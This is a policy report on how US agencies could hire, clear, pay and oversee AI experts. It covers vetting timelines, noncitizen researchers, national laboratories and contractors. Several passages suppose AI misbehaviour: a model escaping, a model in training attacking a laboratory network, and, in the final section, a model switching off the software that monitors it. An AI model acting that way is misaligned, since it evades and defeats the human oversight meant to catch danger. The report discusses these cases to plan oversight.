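DCSA has begun to use AI to speed up vetting. One of its officials said AI could cut parts of the process from months to hours (DiMolfetta, 2026, *AI is taking background checks from 'months to hours,' clearance agency says*). The official described a system that makes "little tiny decisions" and then brings them to a human. In its strategic plan, DCSA promises that people will make every decision about whom to trust. It also wants virtual interviews to become the norm.

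Speeding up one step doesn't necessarily make the whole clearance process fast. If software checks records in an hour but the case then waits four months for an adjudicator, the recruit still waits at least four months.

An older tool, eVetting, automatically approves cases with few or no problems, using rules that officials wrote in advance. Of a planned 68 agencies, 39 use it. For medium-risk jobs that need no clearance, it gets people to work more than 20 days sooner. It also handles Secret-level cases but apparently not Top Secret ones, so for now it would help little with most of a lead AI agency's cleared posts.

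An adjudicator with hundreds of cases formally makes each decision but may start to approve whatever this software suggests. The software may also flag people whose lives are unusual but harmless. AI researchers often have foreign co-authors, investments and frequent moves, so they could be flagged more often than most. DCSA could check for both problems by having experienced adjudicators decide a random sample of cases without seeing the software's suggestions.

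### Past cannabis use

Recruit A's past cannabis use does not necessarily rule out a clearance. The Bond Amendment, a federal statute, forbids agencies from clearing anyone who currently uses illegal drugs, but not someone who has stopped.

Adjudicators consider how recent and frequent past drug use was and whether the person is likely to start again. In 2021 the director of national intelligence told agencies that earlier marijuana use was relevant but should not decide the matter alone. Applicants should stop using it no later than when they sign the form. Agencies can set stricter rules for hiring, and the Energy Department requires a drug test before it processes a Q clearance. The government does not appear to have relaxed the rules across all agencies since the 2021 guidance.

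The administration could go further without Congress. Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, sets the government's clearance policy and could, for example, declare that past cannabis use will not count against applicants who stopped at least a year ago and admit it. This would carry little security risk, since someone who has disclosed a habit is hard to blackmail over it. It would also help recruitment, because people who wrongly assume they can't get a clearance don't apply.

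Lying about past drug use is much riskier for an applicant than the drug use itself. A false answer on the form is a crime, and adjudicators treat dishonesty alone as a reason to refuse a clearance. If Clayton stated a clear rule, people would have less reason to lie.

### When A and C could start

Suppose all four agencies offer jobs to Recruits A and C on January 4, 2027, and sponsor them the same day. The dates below rest on these assumptions:

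- Both recruits complete the form correctly the first time, and DCSA gives them no special priority.
- C has a clean record and gets a preliminary determination in the average 24 days.
- A last used cannabis in December 2025 and says so. Officials need 60 extra days to consider it, which delays both A's first day and A's clearance. The 60 days are a guess.
- A Top Secret or Q clearance takes between 148 days (the government-wide average for the fastest 90%) and 243 (the contractor average for all cases). There is no separate recent average for Q clearances.
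- The NSA takes 9 to 12 months, which is the intelligence agencies' own average, and lets nobody start early.
- The other three agencies have unclassified work for people who are waiting.

| Agency and clearance | C starts work | C gets clearance | A starts work | A gets clearance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Defense Department, Top Secret | January 28, 2027 | June 1 to September 4, 2027 | March 29, 2027 | July 31 to November 3, 2027 |
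| Livermore, Q | January 28, 2027 | June 1 to September 4, 2027 | March 29, 2027 | July 31 to November 3, 2027 |
| NSA, TS/SCI with polygraph | October 4, 2027, to January 4, 2028 | Same dates | December 3, 2027, to March 4, 2028 | Same dates |
| CAISSI, Top Secret if needed | January 28, 2027 | June 1 to September 4, 2027 | March 29, 2027 | July 31 to November 3, 2027 |

The dates don't include the time agencies spend advertising jobs and choosing recruits, or the recruits' notice periods. Compartmented access at the Defense Department would take even longer.

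Three of the rows are the same because DCSA would normally investigate all three cases, and the available figures don't show which department adjudicates fastest. The employers differ in how much a recruit can do before the clearance arrives. At CAISI, C could do almost all of the job from the end of January. At the Defense Department or Livermore, C might spend the spring on unclassified software while the rest of the team trained a classified model.

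The NSA would probably lose C because of the delay, since C could find another job within weeks. A can wait, because A would earn about $125,000 a month in salary and stock in the meantime, but that income is also a reason for A to change their mind. If the NSA had only 12 months to hire its whole staff, it would need to make every offer in the first three months, even if no case took longer than nine months.

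## Recruiting researchers who are not US citizens or have foreign ties

Recruit B has a green card but isn't a US citizen, so B can't get a clearance at any of the four agencies. LawAI left noncitizens out of its emergency hiring plan for this reason, although it acknowledged that they make up a significant portion of the AI experts already in the country.

### What "nearly half from China" means

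Writers on AI policy often repeat that nearly half of the best AI researchers come from China. *Can the US Prevent AGI from Being Stolen?* (AI Frontiers, 2025), for example, used the figure to suggest that a government AI project might be unable to vet many of the people it wanted. The figure comes from a study of authors at the 2022 meeting of NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference. Researchers sorted the authors by where they earned their first degree. *Have Top Chinese AI Researchers Stayed in the United States?* (Sheehan and Zhuang, 2025) calls this a rough proxy for country of origin.

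Where an author went to college is an even rougher proxy for citizenship. It counts a Tsinghua University graduate who became an American ten years ago as Chinese, and a Chinese citizen who went to college in Ohio as American. The figure also covers authors worldwide, including many who have never left China and whom no US agency would try to hire.

The Carnegie Endowment's *Who's Ahead in the Global AI Talent Race?* (2026), the newest count, traced more than 10,000 of the 25,677 authors at NeurIPS 2025. Of those traced, 57% earned their first degree in China and 13% in the United States. More of them worked in China (41%) than in the United States (34%), a reversal since 2022.

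Among authors who work at US institutions, the group that matters to a US recruiter, 38% had a first degree from China in 2022, according to KrASIA's *Chinese AI researchers in US torn between promise, politics*. The Carnegie Endowment found that this share had risen by four percentage points by 2025, which would make it about 42%. The Economist (2026) examined a random sample of 600 papers from the same conference and found a share of roughly 35%, about the same as the share with an American first degree. The two studies chose their authors differently, so the best available estimate is between 35% and 42%.

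Conference authors may not be typical of the people a lead agency would want, because frontier companies publish less than universities do. The Economist also found that 15% of the 483 people credited with work on OpenAI's GPT-5 had a degree from a Chinese institution, but that list included marketing and design staff. By contrast, all 11 researchers Meta named when it opened its Superintelligence Lab in 2025 were immigrants, and seven were born in China (Metz and Tan, 2025, *In the AI race, Chinese talent still drives American research*).

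Nobody publishes the share of frontier researchers who are US citizens. The best substitute is the Council of Economic Advisers' *AI Talent Report* (2025), which found that noncitizens earned 59% of AI-related doctorates from US universities in 2022, but only 11% of AI-related bachelor's degrees. Some of those graduates have since left the country, and others have become citizens. The council's definition of "AI-related" also includes fields that matter for making chips, such as chemical engineering.

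The Economic Innovation Group's *H-1B Workers are Critical for AI Dominance* gives a much lower number. It estimates that people on H-1B visas, the main visa for skilled workers, hold 4.3% of US AI jobs. The estimate excludes green-card holders and people on other visas, and it covers a broad workforce of perhaps 50,000 to 200,000, few of whom do frontier research.

A citizens-only rule therefore restricts an agency most when it hires researchers with doctorates. It matters much less for engineers with bachelor's degrees, like Recruit C, who are mostly citizens.

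### Jobs, clearances and relatives

Citizenship rules apply even to federal jobs that involve no secrets. A 1976 executive order limits the competitive service to US citizens and nationals, though an agency that can't find a qualified citizen may appoint someone else, usually with OPM's approval. The order doesn't cover the excepted service, but yearly spending laws bar most agencies from paying noncitizens for work in the continental United States. Those laws exempt permanent residents who are seeking citizenship, so an agency may still be able to pay B.

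A 1995 order makes only US citizens eligible for security clearances, whether they work for an agency or a contractor. Recently naturalized citizens are as eligible as people born in the US, though investigators may find their backgrounds harder to check.

The same order lets an agency give limited access to a noncitizen with special expertise. The access covers one project, and the agency must be able to investigate the last ten years of the person's life. The person may see only information at a level the government could release to their own country. Contractors' staff get this access through a Limited Access Authorization, which goes no higher than Secret. Limited access could be quite useful to a British researcher but is almost useless to B, because the United States shares virtually no classified information with China.

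Dual citizenship doesn't disqualify anyone by itself. Under the government-wide guidelines, it becomes a problem if the person hides it or acts in ways that conflict with US interests. Dual citizenship is unlikely to affect B, because people who settle abroad and become citizens of another country lose their Chinese nationality under Chinese law.

Relatives abroad matter more. Adjudicators consider how close the applicant is to them, what they do, and whether the government they live under could use them to put pressure on the applicant. A long history in the United States, with a home and family there, counts in the applicant's favor. Parents in Beijing are a much bigger obstacle than parents in Toronto, whether the recruit is a native-born or naturalized citizen.

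### Where B could work

According to NIST, CAISI requires its employees to be US citizens, even though most of the work is unclassified. B could still contribute from outside if B's nonprofit worked with CAISI.

The NSA hires only US citizens. The Defense Department has more legal freedom because 10 U.S.C. 1584 exempts it from the bans on employing and paying noncitizens. It could hire a noncitizen researcher into the excepted service, but most jobs in an AI office within the department require a clearance.

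Livermore is the most likely of the four to hire B, because its scientists work for a contractor and the federal employment rule doesn't cover them. In the defense law for fiscal year 2025, Congress barred citizens of China, Russia, Iran and North Korea from the non-public areas of the nuclear weapons laboratories, but exempted permanent residents. With a green card, B could do unclassified research there, while a Chinese colleague on a work visa would need a waiver from the department. The ban doesn't apply to the other 14 laboratories.

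The Energy Department still treats permanent residents as foreign nationals in its access rules. Under its Order 142.3B, a laboratory needs approval to give foreign nationals access to its sites, information and technology, and people from certain countries face closer checks. The department also bars its employees and its contractors' staff from taking part in recruitment programs run by the Chinese government. The Economist reports that one such program, the Qiming Plan, offers researchers more than 700,000 yuan a year (about $100,000), plus grants and help with housing.

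| Home | Could it employ B now? | What B could do there now | After B becomes a citizen |
|---|---|---|---|
| Defense Department | Yes in law, but unlikely | Unclassified research, if a post needed no clearance | Clearance possible; relatives in China weigh against it |
| Livermore | Yes, with Energy Department review | Unclassified research | Q clearance possible, with the same concern |
| NSA | No | Nothing | Needs TS/SCI and a polygraph before starting |
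| CAISSI | No | Work with the office from a nonprofit | Could start unclassified work quickly |

Waiting for B to become a citizen would take much longer than the 12 months either staffing plan allows. Suppose B got a green card in January 2024. Permanent residents normally wait five years before they can become citizens, so B would qualify in January 2029. If the application then took six months and the Top Secret clearance took the average time, B could see classified information around the start of 2030.

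### The fear of coercion

*America's Superintelligence Project* (Harris and Harris, 2025), a study from the security consultancy Gladstone AI, makes the fullest public case for strict vetting. After more than 100 interviews, Harris and Harris concluded that China had almost certainly penetrated every leading US AI company. They say Chinese pressure begins with small penalties for a target's relatives in China, such as lost medical care or career opportunities, and can escalate to imprisoning relatives and intimidating people on US soil. A former security official told them that during a power outage at a Berkeley dormitory, Chinese students panicked because they could not make a required check-in and feared for their families.

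Harris and Harris rely largely on unnamed sources, so outsiders can't check the Berkeley story or most of the others. No public count exists of researchers whom China has coerced in this way, or of those who refused. Metz and Tan consider the fear of spying well founded and cite the 2023 theft of design details from OpenAI. But a hacker stole them, so a rule about whom OpenAI could employ might not have prevented the theft.

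The argument also doesn't lead to a citizens-only rule. Harris and Harris write that China pressures US citizens of Chinese origin too, particularly those with family or money there. If so, citizenship is a poor test of vulnerability, and an agency would do better to look at each person's circumstances. They accept that there is "a direct trade-off between security and technical bench depth" and propose faster, more thorough vetting with continuous monitoring rather than excluding foreign researchers altogether.

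They also suggest a much larger Limited Access Authorization program, so the project could hire top foreign researchers. Under the present rules, this would help it recruit from allied countries but not from China, where the largest group of researchers took their first degrees. For the program to cover someone like B, the president would have to change the rule that ties access to a person's country of citizenship.

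### The fear of losing researchers

Critics of tighter restrictions argue that the United States would lose more in ability than it gained in security. Helen Toner, of Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, told Metz and Tan that people see a wider crackdown on Chinese researchers as a real threat to US companies' lead.

Most of the established researchers have stayed so far. Sheehan and Zhuang followed 100 researchers with Chinese first degrees who worked at US institutions in 2019. Six years later, 87 were still at US institutions, ten had gone to Chinese ones and three were elsewhere. Those who stayed did so through visa delays and espionage cases that often collapsed. In one survey from that period, 42% of Chinese university researchers said they felt racially profiled by the government.

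The ten who went to China were unusually influential. Two founded companies, two took senior jobs at large technology companies, and five became professors at leading universities. One of the founders, Yang Zhilin, earned his doctorate at Carnegie Mellon. His company, Moonshot AI, makes the Kimi models that many US startups now use.

Younger researchers seem more willing to leave the US, or never come. Among Chinese NeurIPS authors with graduate degrees from abroad, the share who had returned to China rose from 12% in 2019 to 28% in 2025, according to The Economist. China also depends less on returnees than it used to. The Hoover Institution found that more than half of the 356 researchers on DeepSeek's main papers had never had an affiliation outside China. US policy may also discourage foreign researchers from coming or staying. Stan (2026) reported in *China overtakes the US in elite AI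 talent, Carnegie China finds* that the Trump administration has proposed a $103,265 fee for new H-1B visas.

These losses come mainly from immigration policy and better jobs in China, not from federal hiring rules. If CAISSI turns B away, B keeps a good job at a US nonprofit. Even a researcher who feels unwelcome can often find work elsewhere in the country. Yao Shunyu, for example, left Anthropic partly because he objected to its statements about China, and went to Google.

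If the government moved most frontier AI work into one national project and admitted only cleared citizens, hundreds of noncitizens might no longer be able to do their work anywhere in the United States. Some would take up other research, but Chinese companies would have an obvious opportunity to recruit others.

### Fermi, Fuchs and Qian

Both sides can find support in the history of the atomic bomb. Enrico Fermi was still an Italian citizen when he led the team that produced the first controlled nuclear chain reaction, in Chicago in December 1942. The US government had classed him as an enemy alien for most of that year. Edward Teller became a US citizen in 1941, but his parents and sister lived in Hungary, which was at war with the United States. A strict rule on citizenship or foreign relatives would have excluded some of the project's most important scientists.

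Klaus Fuchs shows how much harm one person can do. He was a German communist who fled to Britain, became a British subject in 1942 and came to Los Alamos in 1944 with a British team. He gave the Soviet Union a detailed description of the plutonium bomb, and in 1949 the Soviets tested a close copy. Historians often estimate that spying saved them a year or two.

Fuchs volunteered to spy because he believed in communism, not because anyone threatened his family. British officials had an old report of his politics but gave him access anyway, and the Americans relied on Britain's judgment. A citizens-only rule would have kept him out, but it would not have stopped Theodore Hall or David Greenglass, two New Yorkers who also passed secrets from Los Alamos. Better checks on beliefs and contacts might have caught Fuchs without excluding Fermi.

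Qian Xuesen is the critics' best example. He came to the United States from China in 1935, helped found the Jet Propulsion Laboratory, and worked on secret military projects during World War II while still a Chinese citizen. In 1950 officials accused him of having been a communist and revoked his clearance. When he tried to leave, the government kept him in the country until 1955, partly so that his knowledge would go out of date. He then returned to China and led its missile and space programs. The US government never publicly proved that he had spied.

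China would probably have built missiles without Qian, since it had Soviet help for several years, but it might have taken longer. His case is a strong argument against driving out someone who already knows government secrets, but a weaker one for hiring B, because a researcher who never joins has no such secrets to take away.

The wartime comparison is also weaker because a hostile government can now find its targets more easily. The Manhattan Project hid the names of its scientists, so Hungary had little reason to threaten Teller's parents. AI researchers put their names on papers and list their employers on public profiles. That makes pressuring relatives more practical than it was in 1943, and it is the best reason to take Harris and Harris seriously even though their evidence is anonymous.

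### Splitting the work

An agency could put noncitizens in an open part of the effort and keep a smaller part for people with clearances. Sella Nevo, who led a RAND study of how to protect model weights, told AI Frontiers that most work at AI companies doesn't require direct access to the full weights of a frontier model. He thinks only small groups would have to work under the strictest security.

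Splitting a project into open and closed parts protects weights better than ideas. Harris and Harris warn that an expert could pass on a valuable training method in a ten-minute conversation. The development project would therefore have to separate people as well as computers, and its 200 training specialists could hardly work in the open part. The testing body has fewer such secrets. Most of the models it tests belong to companies that already employ noncitizens, so a citizens-only rule at CAISSI keeps B away from models that B could work on at the companies that make them.

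Much safety research could be done without classified information. B could design evaluations, study why published models misbehave, and develop ways to control AI agents that may be untrustworthy. Perhaps 60 of the 100 posts in the testing body could go to people without clearances. This is a guess that assumes the subject experts, the security engineers and about a third of the evaluators would need them.

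Research on a secret model is harder to divide. B could write a test using a public model, and a cleared colleague could run it on the secret one and report the score. But the score is often not enough, because if the model fails, B may need to read what it did to tell whether it behaved dangerously or the test was faulty. The most capable model may also behave in ways that public models don't, so B would be designing tests for problems B had never seen. The development project would need its own cleared safety researchers with full access to the model, and could not leave safety to the open side.

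Even the open part would need a change in hiring rules, since CAISSI requires citizenship for unclassified jobs too. The president could make that change without waiting for Congress by amending the 1976 order to let agencies hire permanent residents for unclassified AI research. Until then, a lead agency that wanted B would have to place the open research at an Energy Department laboratory, a university or a nonprofit.

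## Staffing through national laboratories and other contractors

An agency can avoid many of the federal limits on pay, appointments and citizenship by paying another organization to employ the people it needs. The Energy Department already does this for most of its work, with about 15,700 federal employees and more than 95,000 contractor employees, according to its *DOE Corporate Overview* (2024).

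### Who does what at Livermore

The government owns the land, buildings and computers at Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory. Lawrence Livermore National Security, a company whose members include the University of California and the engineering firm Bechtel, operates the laboratory and employs its scientists. The Energy Department sets the laboratory's goals, pays its approved costs and keeps federal staff at the site to supervise, while the company decides how to organize the research. A federal official who is unhappy with a Livermore scientist can't fire or demote them and has to raise the matter with the company.

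Contractors run all but one of the Department of Energy's 17 national laboratories, an arrangement called government-owned, contractor-operated. Under a department rule, *Subpart 970.15—Contracting by Negotiation* (2024), the contracts typically reimburse the operator's costs and add an incentive fee.

The operator is responsible for running the site safely. After an accident, the department can cut the operator's fee, fine the operator or eventually replace it. Taxpayers may still pay for the damage, because the department covers its contractors' liability for nuclear accidents under the Price-Anderson Act. The act doesn't cover AI, so a contract for the development project would have to settle who pays for the damage if someone steals the model or it escapes.

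### From Los Alamos to today's laboratories

In early 1943 J. Robert Oppenheimer, the first director of Los Alamos, was willing to let the Army commission his scientists as officers. Isidor Rabi, Robert Bacher and other physicists objected to doing research under military discipline. The Army let the scientists start as civilians, and they remained civilians throughout the war. The University of California agreed to manage the laboratory that year, according to its *UC National Laboratories*. It hired and paid the scientists with the Army's money, while the Army built and guarded the site. Some AI researchers today might also accept a job at a university-run laboratory that they would refuse from a military department.

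Poneman, a former deputy energy secretary, explains in *Putting the [Department of] Energy into AI, and Vice Versa* that the rest of the Manhattan Project also relied on contractors. President Roosevelt turned to companies such as DuPont and Union Carbide because he knew the government lacked the technical and managerial capacity to succeed alone. Poneman thinks the comparison with AI is limited because companies already own most of the relevant technology, but he believes the laboratories that grew out of the project could still be useful.

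After the war Congress gave the program to a civilian agency, the Atomic Energy Commission, which kept the contractors. The Los Alamos Scientific Laboratory issued its *Manhattan District History* under the commission, but the cover still carries the number of the university's wartime contract. Congress abolished the commission in 1974 and moved its laboratories to another agency, which became part of the new Energy Department in 1977.

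The University of California ran Los Alamos alone until 2006. After repeated safety and security lapses, the Department of Energy opened the contract to competition, and a team of the university and Bechtel beat Lockheed Martin and the University of Texas, according to the Los Angeles Times' *UC Retains Contract for Los Alamos*. After further problems, that team's company lost the contract in 2018 to Triad, a new company whose members are Texas A&M, the nonprofit Battelle and, again, the University of California. Physics Today's *UC hangs on to the Los Alamos contract* (2018) put the contract's value at $2.5 billion a year.

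A new operator normally keeps most of the existing staff. This would be a considerable advantage for a long AI project, because the government could change the management without losing the people who understood the model. For the same reason, changing the contractor may not change much about how the laboratory works.

### Pay above the civil-service cap

Gallo's *Federally Funded Research and Development Centers (FFRDCs)* (2026) explains that many federal restrictions on pay and hiring don't apply to the laboratories because contractors run them. Congress instead limits how much of a contractor employee's compensation the government will reimburse. A 2013 law set the limit at $487,000 and tied it to national labor costs, and by 2025 it had reached $671,000, according to the White House's *Contractor Compensation Cap for Contracts Awarded on or after June 24, 2014* (2024).

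In *Government Contractor Compensation Cap for Calendar Year (CY) 2026*, Shire and Buchanan (2026), consultants to government contractors, calculated a compensation limit of $695,000 for 2026. They used the legal formula because the official notice was late. The limit is about three and a half times the General Schedule cap of $197,200, though it includes bonuses and deferred pay as well as salary. A contractor may pay more from its own money, and an agency head can approve narrow exceptions for scientists and engineers.

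The contracts impose tighter limits. The *Prime Contract* for Fermilab, a physics laboratory near Chicago, normally limits what the government will reimburse for anyone's pay, including bonuses, to the base salary it reimburses for the director. A federal contracting officer can make exceptions in unusual cases. The department uses standard clauses, so Livermore probably has a similar limit. If its director's base salary were $450,000 (an invented figure), Livermore would need an exception to match Recruit A's $500,000.

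One of the department's rules, *970.3102-506 Compensation for personal services*, generally lets the contractor set individual pay, including scientists' salaries, within pay systems and budgets that the department has approved. A contracting officer must approve individual pay above a certain threshold.

Raises for a whole group are harder. Fermilab can give them without advance approval if the total stays within the average increase projected by a national salary survey. For larger raises, it normally has to send the department a market analysis. These rules suit a stable workforce, but they could leave a laboratory far behind if AI engineers' pay rose another 30% in a year. The National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA), the part of the department that oversees Livermore, aims to decide requests for better pay or benefits within 60 days, but Government Executive (2024) reported that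 it doesn't formally track how long those decisions take.

Money is the final limit. Livermore spent about $2.2 billion of federal research money in fiscal year 2024. At $695,000 each, the development project's 1,000 people would cost $695 million a year, nearly a third of that amount, not counting chips. Congress would have to provide more money, or Livermore would have to drop other work. Dabbs and Marshall (2025) reported in *How Chris Wright is remaking the national labs* that the administration's budget proposal for fiscal year 2026 would have made deep cuts to major research programs at the laboratories while putting more into AI and a few other priorities.

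It is hard to tell how much the laboratories use their freedom on pay for AI staff. Livermore's job notices give salary ranges, as California law requires, but neither the laboratory nor the department appears to publish how many AI specialists it employs, what they earn on average or how many leave for companies. In July 2026 GAO recommended that NNSA analyze the science and engineering workforce that its weapons laboratories need.

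Livermore could still make Recruit A a better offer than any federal agency. Even $695,000 would be less than half of the $1.5 million A makes a year now, but it is far more than the $400,000 available in the best-paid federal program. Laboratory staff also have more freedom to earn money outside their jobs. According to a presentation from Jefferson Lab, another of the 17 laboratories, they can consult for industry and take part in start-ups based on the laboratory's technology. The criminal conflict-of-interest law for federal employees doesn't apply to them, although the laboratories have their own rules. Livermore could also match $180,000 for Recruit C without deciding which federal grade a year at a startup is worth.

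### Who works on the Genesis Mission

The Genesis Mission, the department's program to build AI for science, shows what the laboratories can already staff. The mission can draw on the expertise of about 40,000 people, according to the usual figure, which ExecutiveGov gives for the department's scientists, engineers and technical staff and specialists from companies combined. Most of them presumably have other work as well, and the department doesn't appear to have published how many work on Genesis full-time.

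According to the Department of Energy, the laboratories have organized their staff into teams, including one that prepares scientific data for AI and another that connects the laboratories' computers with cloud services and research facilities. These teams are the closest federal equivalent to the development project's data and infrastructure specialists, though preparing experimental data is different from collecting text and code for a general-purpose model.

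By mid-2026 more than 15 agencies had joined the Genesis Mission, bringing roughly $5 billion in research investment and 33 scientific challenges, according to GovCIO Media's *More Agencies Join Genesis Mission to Further AI-Enabled Research* (2026). NIST and the Defense Department are among them, so they could get AI work from the laboratories without hiring anyone.

CDO Magazine (2026) reported that Genesis also aims to train 100,000 scientists and engineers in AI over ten years. That target mostly concerns people who will use AI in their own fields, so it is a poor measure of the supply of people who can train a frontier model. The Department of Energy asked universities, companies and others for ideas on finding and training staff in January 2026, and published its *Genesis Mission RFI Analysis* (2026) in July, eight months after the mission began.

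Darío Gil, the under secretary who leads the mission, told Congress that he would judge it by its computing capacity, the quality of its data, the problems its models can solve and how many scientists use them. AIP's report on his testimony mentions no staffing target. Gil has also said that the laboratories need a new generation of AI supercomputers alongside their existing machines, according to Nextgov's *Energy expects Genesis Mission will double R&D productivity in coming decade* (2026). Livermore would struggle to attract training specialists at any salary if it didn't have enough chips.

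### RAND, MITRE and other research centers

The contractor-run laboratories belong to a larger legal category, federally funded research and development centers (FFRDCs). Twelve federal agencies sponsor the 41 FFRDCs. Many of those outside the contractor-run laboratories do studies or engineering for a sponsor without a government-owned laboratory. RAND runs four FFRDCs, which spent about $235 million of federal research money in fiscal year 2024, and MITRE runs six, which spent about $2.4 billion.

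A sponsor can give an FFRDC sensitive government data and companies' trade secrets. In return, the center must be free of organizational conflicts of interest, and it can't use this access to compete with companies for federal research contracts. These rules suit the testing body because OpenAI would have less reason to fear showing an unreleased model to MITRE than to an engineer on leave from Anthropic. Poneman describes similar work at Idaho National Laboratory, which helps competing companies design nuclear reactors and uses separate teams to protect their secrets.

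When a contract with RAND or MITRE ends, the experts and much of their knowledge stay with the contractor. But these relationships last a long time. The contracts usually last five years and are renewable, and RAND has run its center for the Air Force since 1946.

Each year since 1993, Congress has barred the Defense Department from creating new FFRDCs. It also limits the staff-years the department can buy from existing ones. Defense officials told GAO in 2018 that demand far exceeded that limit, so an AI project would have to displace other work. The department could instead use one of its 15 university-affiliated research centers, which have similar long-term relationships with their sponsors.

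Neither restriction applies to the Commerce Department, and NIST already sponsors one FFRDC, a cybersecurity center that MITRE runs. CAISI might be able to get some cybersecurity tests done there sooner than it could hire its own evaluators. But the center is small, with $23.6 million of federal research spending in fiscal year 2024, and it can only do work that fits its purpose. To create a new FFRDC for AI, NIST would have to show that no existing organization could do the work as well. It would also need enough expertise of its own to review the results, as Gallo notes. An office with a staff of about 20 might find that difficult.

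### Service contractors and frontier companies

Defense and intelligence agencies also hire companies such as Booz Allen Hamilton and Leidos to supply staff, who often work in the agency's offices beside its employees. A company that already has cleared engineers can sometimes provide one much faster than the agency could recruit and clear a new employee. Federal staff see the contractors' work every day, which makes it easier to check, but the contractors may become the only people who know how a system works. The agency may then lose that knowledge if the company moves them to another client or a competitor hires them.

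A Defense Department comparison, which GAO reviewed in 2018, found that neither civilian employees nor service contractors were generally cheaper. Which group cost less depended on the job, the location and the person's experience. In 2014 GAO found that eight civilian intelligence agencies could not reliably show how many contract staff they used or what those staff cost.

Contracts with frontier AI companies give the government access to people it would struggle to hire directly. In June and July 2025 the Defense Department made agreements worth up to $200 million each, first with OpenAI and then with Anthropic, Google and xAI. Under such an agreement, the company's employees could work on a government project while keeping their salary and stock.

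The company keeps the model's weights, its training methods and its staff. Federal experts can test the finished model but usually can't see how the company made it, so they can't judge the work as well as officials at a government-owned laboratory can. The company also can't independently test its own model or a competitor's. The government and the company may also get into a dispute over terms, as the Department of War and Anthropic did.

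The Defense, Energy and Homeland Security Departments can use "other transaction" agreements, which are exempt from many procurement rules, but according to LawAI, the Commerce Department can't. These agreements are mainly for research and prototypes, so an agency shouldn't use one simply to hire staff.

| Route | Where the knowledge is when the contract ends | How well federal staff can judge the work | Main limit |
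|---|---|---|---|
| Energy Department laboratory | Mostly with staff who stay at a government site | Well, if the department has enough experts | Budgets and approved pay plans |
| Center run by RAND or MITRE | With the center's staff | Fairly well, since the sponsor must be able to review results | No new centers for the Defense Department |
| Service contractor | Partly in agency systems, partly with staff who may leave | They see it daily but may come to depend on it | Turnover and loss of in-house skill |
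| Frontier AI company | With the company | They can test the model but seldom its training | Conflicts of interest and the company's consent |

### Decisions that only officials can make

Federal rules bar contractors from performing "inherently governmental" functions, which involve using discretion or making value judgments on the government's behalf. Contractors may gather information and give advice. For example, MITRE could measure a model's ability to carry out cyberattacks, but only the NSA's director can decide that the model is a "covered frontier model" under the June order. Contractors also can't direct federal employees, so a Livermore scientist couldn't manage CAISSI's evaluators.

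Contractors may do some work that is close to what only government employees may do, such as evaluating another contractor's performance, but the agency has to watch them closely. This could apply to a good deal of AI testing, whenever the government is buying the model that the contractor tests. LawAI explains that the agency must have enough of its own experts to check the contractor's work and come up with alternatives. It must also decide in advance how an official will review the contractor's important decisions.

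The bar guarantees that an official signs the decision, but the official may not understand it. Suppose a contractor reports that a model gives no useful help with making a pathogen. The model may lack the ability, or the testers may have asked the wrong questions. An official who can't tell the difference will probably accept the report. To avoid this, at a guess, the testing body might need about 20 of its 100 people to be federal employees, enough to repeat important tests and cover each scientific subject.

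Some decisions could not wait for an official. If a model being trained at Livermore began attacking the laboratory's network, an engineer would have to stop it within minutes. The department could approve rules beforehand for when to do so.

### How well the government oversees contractors

GAO has considered the Energy Department's contract management at high risk of fraud, waste, abuse and mismanagement since the early 1990s. In 2009 it narrowed that warning to major contracts and projects at NNSA and the department's nuclear cleanup office. In 2025 it noted some progress but still found problems with workforce planning and with costs and schedules on construction projects.

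One reason is a shortage of federal staff. According to GAO's *National Nuclear Security Administration* (2024), NNSA has about 1,800 employees to oversee more than 55,000 contractors, or roughly one for every 30. The agency has trouble recruiting and keeping federal employees, partly because other agencies and companies want the same skills.

The cleanup office has worse staffing problems. Its federal staff fell from 1,272 in fiscal year 2023 to 856 in fiscal year 2025, according to Nuclear News' *GAO* (2026). GAO's *Nuclear Waste Cleanup* (2026) reports that 45% of the office's posts were vacant, up from 17% in the previous review, and that almost half of the vacancies were in critical jobs such as nuclear safety. GAO had already linked the office's staffing problems to delays, cost overruns and accidents. The office oversees nuclear waste cleanup, so these figures are only a rough guide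 for an AI office. But an AI office that moved its experts to a contractor and then lost its remaining federal staff could easily have the same problems.

Others complain that the department supervises too much. In 2013 three think tanks, including the conservative Heritage Foundation and the liberal Center for American Progress, argued that hundreds of federal staff were double-checking decisions that laboratory managers should make. This criticism and GAO's findings can both be true, because a department can have plenty of people approving routine purchases and too few who understand the most dangerous work.

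The department has responded partly by relying more on the laboratories' own performance data. The National Academy of Public Administration urged caution in 2013 because the laboratories' systems for collecting these data varied in quality. Under this approach, a laboratory building a frontier model would also supply most of the evidence on whether it was safe, so CAISSI or another outside body would have to run separate tests.

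Oversight of FFRDCs also has gaps. GAO found in 2022 that the Pentagon office in charge of them lacked yearly access to information on how well they performed. In 2024, GAO found that the Department of Homeland Security relied on incomplete surveys of the officials who used its centers' work.

Replacing a poor operator is slow. In 2009 the Energy Department estimated that a contract competition took about 18 months of its staff's time and that each bidder spent $3 million to $5 million. The department concluded that new contractors had mostly performed no better than the old ones. A competition would take too long for an AI project that needed new management within weeks.

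### Experts on retainer

Contracts are perhaps most useful in an emergency. LawAI proposes "zero-hour" arrangements, in which experts hold clearances and stay on retainer until the government needs them. An agency could also sign a broad contract with several organizations in advance and order work from them as needed. Setting up such a contract usually takes at least several months, but the agency can then place an order within weeks, or a month or two at most. The Federal Emergency Management Agency has long used advance contracts to prepare for disasters.

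The government already has a contract of this type, Alliant 2, that covers AI. It seems intended mainly for modernizing agencies' computer systems, so it may not include people who can work out why a frontier model is misbehaving. If no suitable contract exists and the need is urgent, an agency can skip the normal competition. Choosing a vendor under the ordinary rules can take up to two years. Even without that delay, the vendor's staff would still need any security clearances they lack and time to learn how the agency works.

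Retainers are a poor way to fill the testing body's permanent posts, because someone who comes in only for emergencies can't test every new model. They also depend on the contractor's cooperation. Only a few companies have the necessary experts, so the agency may have little choice of supplier or power over the price. A contract could include a penalty for failing to send staff, but a company trying to contain its own escaped model would probably pay it.

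## Keeping expert staff and protecting their freedom to object

An agency that has hired and cleared its experts still has to keep them and listen when they think something is dangerous. Much depends on its safety culture, the shared habits that determine whether staff notice, report and act on danger when doing so requires sacrifice.

### How personnel rules affect a warning

Suppose Recruit C has joined the development project and notices that a model in training sometimes switches off the software that monitors it. To prevent harm, C must recognize that this is serious and report it to someone who understands it, and that person must be able to stop the training. Personnel rules can hinder each of these steps.

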